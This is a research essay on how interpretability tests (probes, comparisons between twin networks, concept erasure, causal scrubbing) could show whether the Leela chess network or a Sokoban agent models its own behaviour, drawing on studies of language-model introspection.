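Leela's network missed about 1,140 of the 10,000 general puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues used, which is enough errors for the first label. But its output already gives some warning of them. An error should be more likely when the network gives its top two moves 35% and 33% than when it gives them 90% and 3%. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that in language models, the margin between output scores accounted for most of the gap between what internal probes detected and what the models answered. A chess probe for coming errors would therefore have to beat a simple rule based on the move probabilities.

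### Comparing a network with its twin

Suppose that networks A and B have the same design and playing strength but started training from different random numbers. Researchers take a set of positions, let A move, supply a strong reply, and record where A's next move lands. They then train one probe to predict that square from A's activations on the starting position, and another of the same size to predict it from B's. They repeat this for B's moves. These are invented results:

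| Activations from | Predicting A's later move | Predicting B's later move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 63% |
| B | 62% | 71% |

Each network's activations predict its own moves about eight points better than its twin's activations do. This holds for both networks, so the gap can't simply come from one network's activations being easier to read.

The overall gap also hides how much the networks differ. Suppose they would play the same later move in 80% of positions, and that both probes for A's moves get 75% of these right. In the other 20%, A's own probe is right half the time and the probe on B only 10% of the time. The totals are then

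0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70%

0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 10% = 62%

so where the networks disagree, the gap is 40 points.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran this kind of comparison on three language models of similar size. They trained probes to predict from a question whether a given model would answer it correctly. The models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Over all questions, probes on another model's activations usually did about as well as probes on the model's own. When the team tested only on questions where the models differed, probes on the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual recall, but none for mathematics. They still trained the probes on all the questions. A probe trained only on the subset, where one model's success always means the other's failure, could have learned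 to invert the other model's signal.

The factual gap may reflect memory, since each model retrieves what it learned in its own training. Chess might show a similar split, because forced mates follow from the rules, whereas a preference between two quiet moves may be specific to one training run.

### Why a gap needn't mean a self-model

A's activations could predict A's moves better than B's activations do even if A has no self-model, because the same weights compute both A's activations and its later moves. Suppose A's attention heads handle long bishop retreats badly. In the starting position, they fail to detect the best follow-up, a bishop retreat, so A's activations represent a pawn push as best instead. Two moves later, the same heads fail to detect the retreat again, and A pushes the pawn. A probe on A's activations correctly predicts the pawn push, while a probe on B's activations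 predicts the retreat. A's activations are wrong about which move is best, but they don't represent the fact that A makes this mistake.

Shared weights make some gap likely anyway, so the comparison is more informative when it finds none. Finding no gap even where the twins play differently would be good evidence that the information about later moves that the probe can read isn't specific to the network. Like any probing result, it wouldn't cover information the probe can't read.

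A test for self-prediction needs positions where a network rates one move best but plays another. Leela's "forgotten" puzzles, in which the last layers replace the winning move with a quiet one, provide some. When the value output is applied after each move, it almost always rates the winning move higher than the one the policy plays. If activations after layer 10 marked the winning move as good and also predicted the quiet move that the last layers will substitute, that would be evidence of self-prediction. Probes could test for both on positions they were not trained on.

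A third comparison, for the Sokoban agent, could follow *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), which asks a language model to judge the temperature, a setting for randomness, at which it has just written a sentence. The paper compares this judgement with those made by the same model shown the sentence afresh and by a different model. A Sokoban version would compare a running agent with an identical copy whose memory is empty, both looking at the same board. If only the running agent's activations predicted that it was about to pace, the information would have to come from the state of its calculation, since the weights and the board are the same.

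### What a positive finding looks like

The most developed studies of self-prediction use language models, because these can answer questions about themselves. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 70B to answer questions about its own hypothetical responses, such as what the second character of its answer to a given prompt would be. They trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's 31.8% of the time. More training examples about Llama raised GPT-4o's score only to 35.2%. In the reverse experiment, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o.

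A second experiment is a better template for testing game-playing networks. The team took the GPT-4o that they had trained to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by training it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new training on questions about itself. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A chess version would train a network into a new habit and check whether its internal forecasts of its own moves changed to match, separately from its judgement of which move is best.

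The advantage disappeared in harder cases. Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would give in to hints or follow-up questions, but GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting the same thing about Llama.

GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, so Binder's comparison is a loose one. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models, including some that differ only in their random initialization. They asked each model which of two sentences was better English, and compared its answers with the probabilities that it and the other models gave the sentences. A model's answers matched another model's probabilities more closely when the two models were similar, but they matched its own probabilities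 no better than this similarity predicted. The two results are compatible, because Song and colleagues added no training, and Binder and colleagues found that their models predicted themselves poorly until trained. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) stresses that such conclusions rest on null results, a weakness they share with failed probes.

Singh and colleagues note that even the positive result fits self-simulation, an explanation Binder's team had proposed. The model works out internally what it would say, then reads off the second character. This would give it privileged access, but not second-order computation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, but doesn't count this as awareness of their own processing. Self-simulation closely resembles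 Leela's look-ahead, in which the piece-movement heads that process the current position also seem to work out later moves.

Other studies found less evidence that models have privileged access to themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their own behaviour from a record of their past behaviour, and their predictions correlated at 0.19 with what they did. An outside model given the same record reached 0.28. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models had predicted labels computed from their own activations, and found that classifiers that saw only the input matched or beat the models. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed.

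### Planting a self-model to see whether the test finds it

If a test finds no self-model in Leela, the reason may be that the test cannot detect one. Running the same test on a network known to have a self-model would provide a positive control.

*From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, is the closest existing example, though it studies a small recurrent network that predicts a changing signal rather than a game player. The network's own actions alter part of the signal, and Ye trained its memory to register whether it was currently acting. In a comparison network, random actions with similar statistics replaced the network's own. A classifier could read this state with 95.3% accuracy in the first network and 91.9% in the second. Ye then removed the training signal and ran both networks for 5,000 more steps with frozen parameters. Accuracy stayed at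 94.9% in the first and fell to 53.9% in the second. The network's actions also leave a trace in the signal it receives, so the classifier may partly be detecting that trace.

Another of Ye's results is a reason for caution in designing tests, because it shows that a system can use its own actions without encoding them in a form a probe can read. The network could take its own actions into account when predicting the signal, but a probe detected only 12.3% of the moments just after the network had stopped acting, even though training had pushed the network to mark them.

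One way to test a Sokoban agent for a self-model is to vary its thinking time, giving it one tick of computation per move on some levels and five on others, without showing the number on the board. An agent that tracked the number could pace for longer before a risky push when it had only one tick. A probe alone wouldn't be enough to show this tracking, because plans settle faster with more ticks and the probe might detect only how settled the plan is. Researchers would also have to write "one tick" into the memory of an agent with five and see whether it paced more.

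The other way is to make actions slip. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, uses a simple example in which a step left or right sometimes fails and leaves the agent where it was. Suppose that in Sokoban a slip sends the agent sideways instead, and that the shortest route runs along five squares where any slip would push a box into a corner. A detour takes eight more steps and costs 0.8 points. Finishing the level earns 10. Ignoring other rewards and discounting, the choice depends on how often the agent slips:

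| Chance of a slip per step | Chance of at least one slip in five steps | Expected loss on the short route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 0.5 points | short |
| 10% | 41% | 4.1 points | detour |

The board is the same in both rows, so an agent can choose well only if its memory tracks its slips. Even then, the agent might represent a slippery floor rather than its own unreliability. Varying the number of ticks avoids this ambiguity because it changes nothing in the game.

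With such agents, researchers could measure how far to trust a negative result. Suppose they train 20 agents that must track their ticks and 20 that always get three, and their test flags 18 of the first group and one of the second. Someone who thinks it equally likely that an ordinary agent has a self-model or lacks one, and then sees the test find nothing, should lower the probability of a self-model to

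0.5 × 0.10 / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 10%

If the test flagged only eight of the first group, the probability would fall only to 39%. Both figures assume that a self-model that arises on its own would be as easy to detect as a planted one. It could well be harder to detect, so the control agents should include some for which tracking ticks is only slightly useful.

### Erasing the information and watching the play

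Amnesic probing tests whether a network needs a piece of information by removing that information from the activations and measuring how much worse the network does its normal task. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) removes the information by making the smallest change to the activations, measured by squared distance, after which no linear classifier can predict it better than a constant guess.

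For a yes-or-no label, this means making the average activations the same for both answers. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated activations, which average (2, 1) in positions where the network is about to err and (0, 1) in an equal number of positions where it isn't. Setting the first activation to 1 everywhere gives both groups an average of (1, 1). A position with activations (2.4, 0.7) becomes (1, 0.7), so it keeps whatever the second activation encoded.

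If this erasure made Leela play worse, and by more than erasing a random direction did, Leela would be using something that the erasure removed. That could still be a correlated fact about the position, such as an exposed king. To claim a self-model, researchers would have to show that the drop in play remained after they controlled for the ordinary chess concepts that predict errors.

An erasure test could miss a real effect for several reasons. A later layer could recompute the erased information, so researchers would have to repeat the erasure after every layer, and in the Sokoban agent at every tick. That agent recovers well, since it still solves about a third of levels without its stored plans. The network could also keep the information in a nonlinear form, which LEACE does not remove. Finally, a self-model might matter only rarely. If it improved the move in one position in 200, the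 network would solve 50 fewer puzzles out of 10,000 after erasure. Leela's network solved 129 fewer puzzles even under the most successful steering by Sandmann and colleagues, so a loss of 50 could easily disappear among other changes. A better test set would contain positions where knowing its own weaknesses would change the network's best choice.

### Accounting for everything

Probes, twins and erasure all require researchers to guess what the self-model would represent. With a complete account of the mechanism, they could instead check whether any part tracks the network itself. The account of the Sokoban agent is among the most detailed for a network of its size, but it leaves 21 of the agent's 96 channels unlabeled.

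These 21 are among the 37 channels outside the planning group. Replacing those 37 cut the number of levels solved by 10.5%, but an unnoticed self-model could contribute more than that. As *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* explains, the channels could still compute new values from the current board. A self-model that the agent rebuilt at every move would therefore have survived. The 29 combined channels, which mix several directions, could also hold something besides the plan.

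Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests an explanation of a network by replacing its activations. Researchers state which differences between inputs should affect each part of the network. They then swap in activations from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent, and check whether the network still performs as well. For the Sokoban agent, they could claim that the 21 unlabelled channels contain nothing it needs, and fill them at every tick with values from unrelated levels. If the agent still solved about 76.6% of medium levels, as it normally does, an important self-model in those channels would be unlikely. If it solved 60%, the explanation would be missing something, which might or might not concern the agent itself.

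Compact proofs go further by turning an explanation into a guarantee. Running a network on every possible input would establish its accuracy exactly, but the 8×8 interior of a Sokoban board allows 2⁶⁴ arrangements of walls alone, which would take almost 600,000 years to check at a million per second. A good explanation lets researchers treat many inputs at once, which gives a shorter proof that accuracy is at least some value. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced the approach in 2024, with very small networks. A similar proof might guarantee that the Sokoban agent solves at least 70% of levels whatever values the 21 channels take, which would show that it doesn't need information from those channels to perform that well.

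Either method would be hard to apply to the Sokoban agent, and far harder to apply to Leela's much larger network. Even a complete account would need interpretation. For example, the strength of a path channel ranks competing routes, and somebody could interpret it as the agent's confidence in its own plan.

### Would training produce a self-model?

Theory might make a self-model more or less likely before anyone runs these tests. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. They consider agents that receive a goal along with the current state. A goal can consist of up to n subgoals in sequence, and the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. For any such agent, researchers can estimate the probability P that an action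 leads from one state to another, using only the agent's choices, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.11 if the agent can handle 51 subgoals and 0.03 if it can handle 501.

The proof relies on the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a step succeeds 90% of the time. Researchers ask the agent to try it ten times and let it choose between two goals, at most k successes or more than k. For k = 8, "more than 8" is the better choice because it has a 74% probability. For k = 9, "at most 9" is better, at 65%. A competent agent therefore switches from "more than k" to "at most k" between k = 8 and k = 9, which shows that the success rate is near 90%. Cifuentes extended the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that the agent can't fully observe.

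Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needs no such model if it only has to achieve its goals with its next action. Their main theorem doesn't apply directly to Leela's network or the Sokoban agent, because each trained for a single goal and can't be given another. Where the theorem does apply, it shows that the agent's choices contain the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

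More importantly, the theorem's model is of the environment, so it predicts the consequences of each action but not which action the agent will take. An agent that always finds the best move can work out its future from the rules alone, but one that makes mistakes has a reason to know about them. Suppose a chess network can choose between line X, which wins only if it later finds a long bishop retreat, and line Y, where simple moves win 60% of the time. If the network finds the retreat in 30% of games and otherwise loses, X wins 100% of the time with best play but only 30% with the network's own play. Y is therefore the better choice for this network, while X is better for an engine that finds the retreat by searching.

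Leela learned from games played with search, so its training would favour position X. A network trained on its own games without search would learn to prefer position Y. Its value output would then contain information about its own weakness, but perhaps only as a belief that positions like X are bad. If a stronger player took over the network's games, that belief could stay the same even though it would then be wrong.

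A self-model has a clearer use when planning takes a lot of computation. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) discusses Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent that is uncertain even about its own strategy. Instead of planning, Self-AIXI evaluates an action by using models of itself and its environment to predict what it will do afterwards. Earlier work suggested that Self-AIXI would come to act optimally, which requires its own policy to be among those its self-model includes, but that work didn't construct a set of policies for which this holds.

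Neither game network has much need to track its own state. Leela's network always does the same amount of calculation. The Sokoban agent has more reason to track its state, because its plans take time to settle, but training could meet that need by giving it a general tendency to pace while its path channels conflict. A fixed tendency would work less well for an agent whose thinking time changed from level to level.
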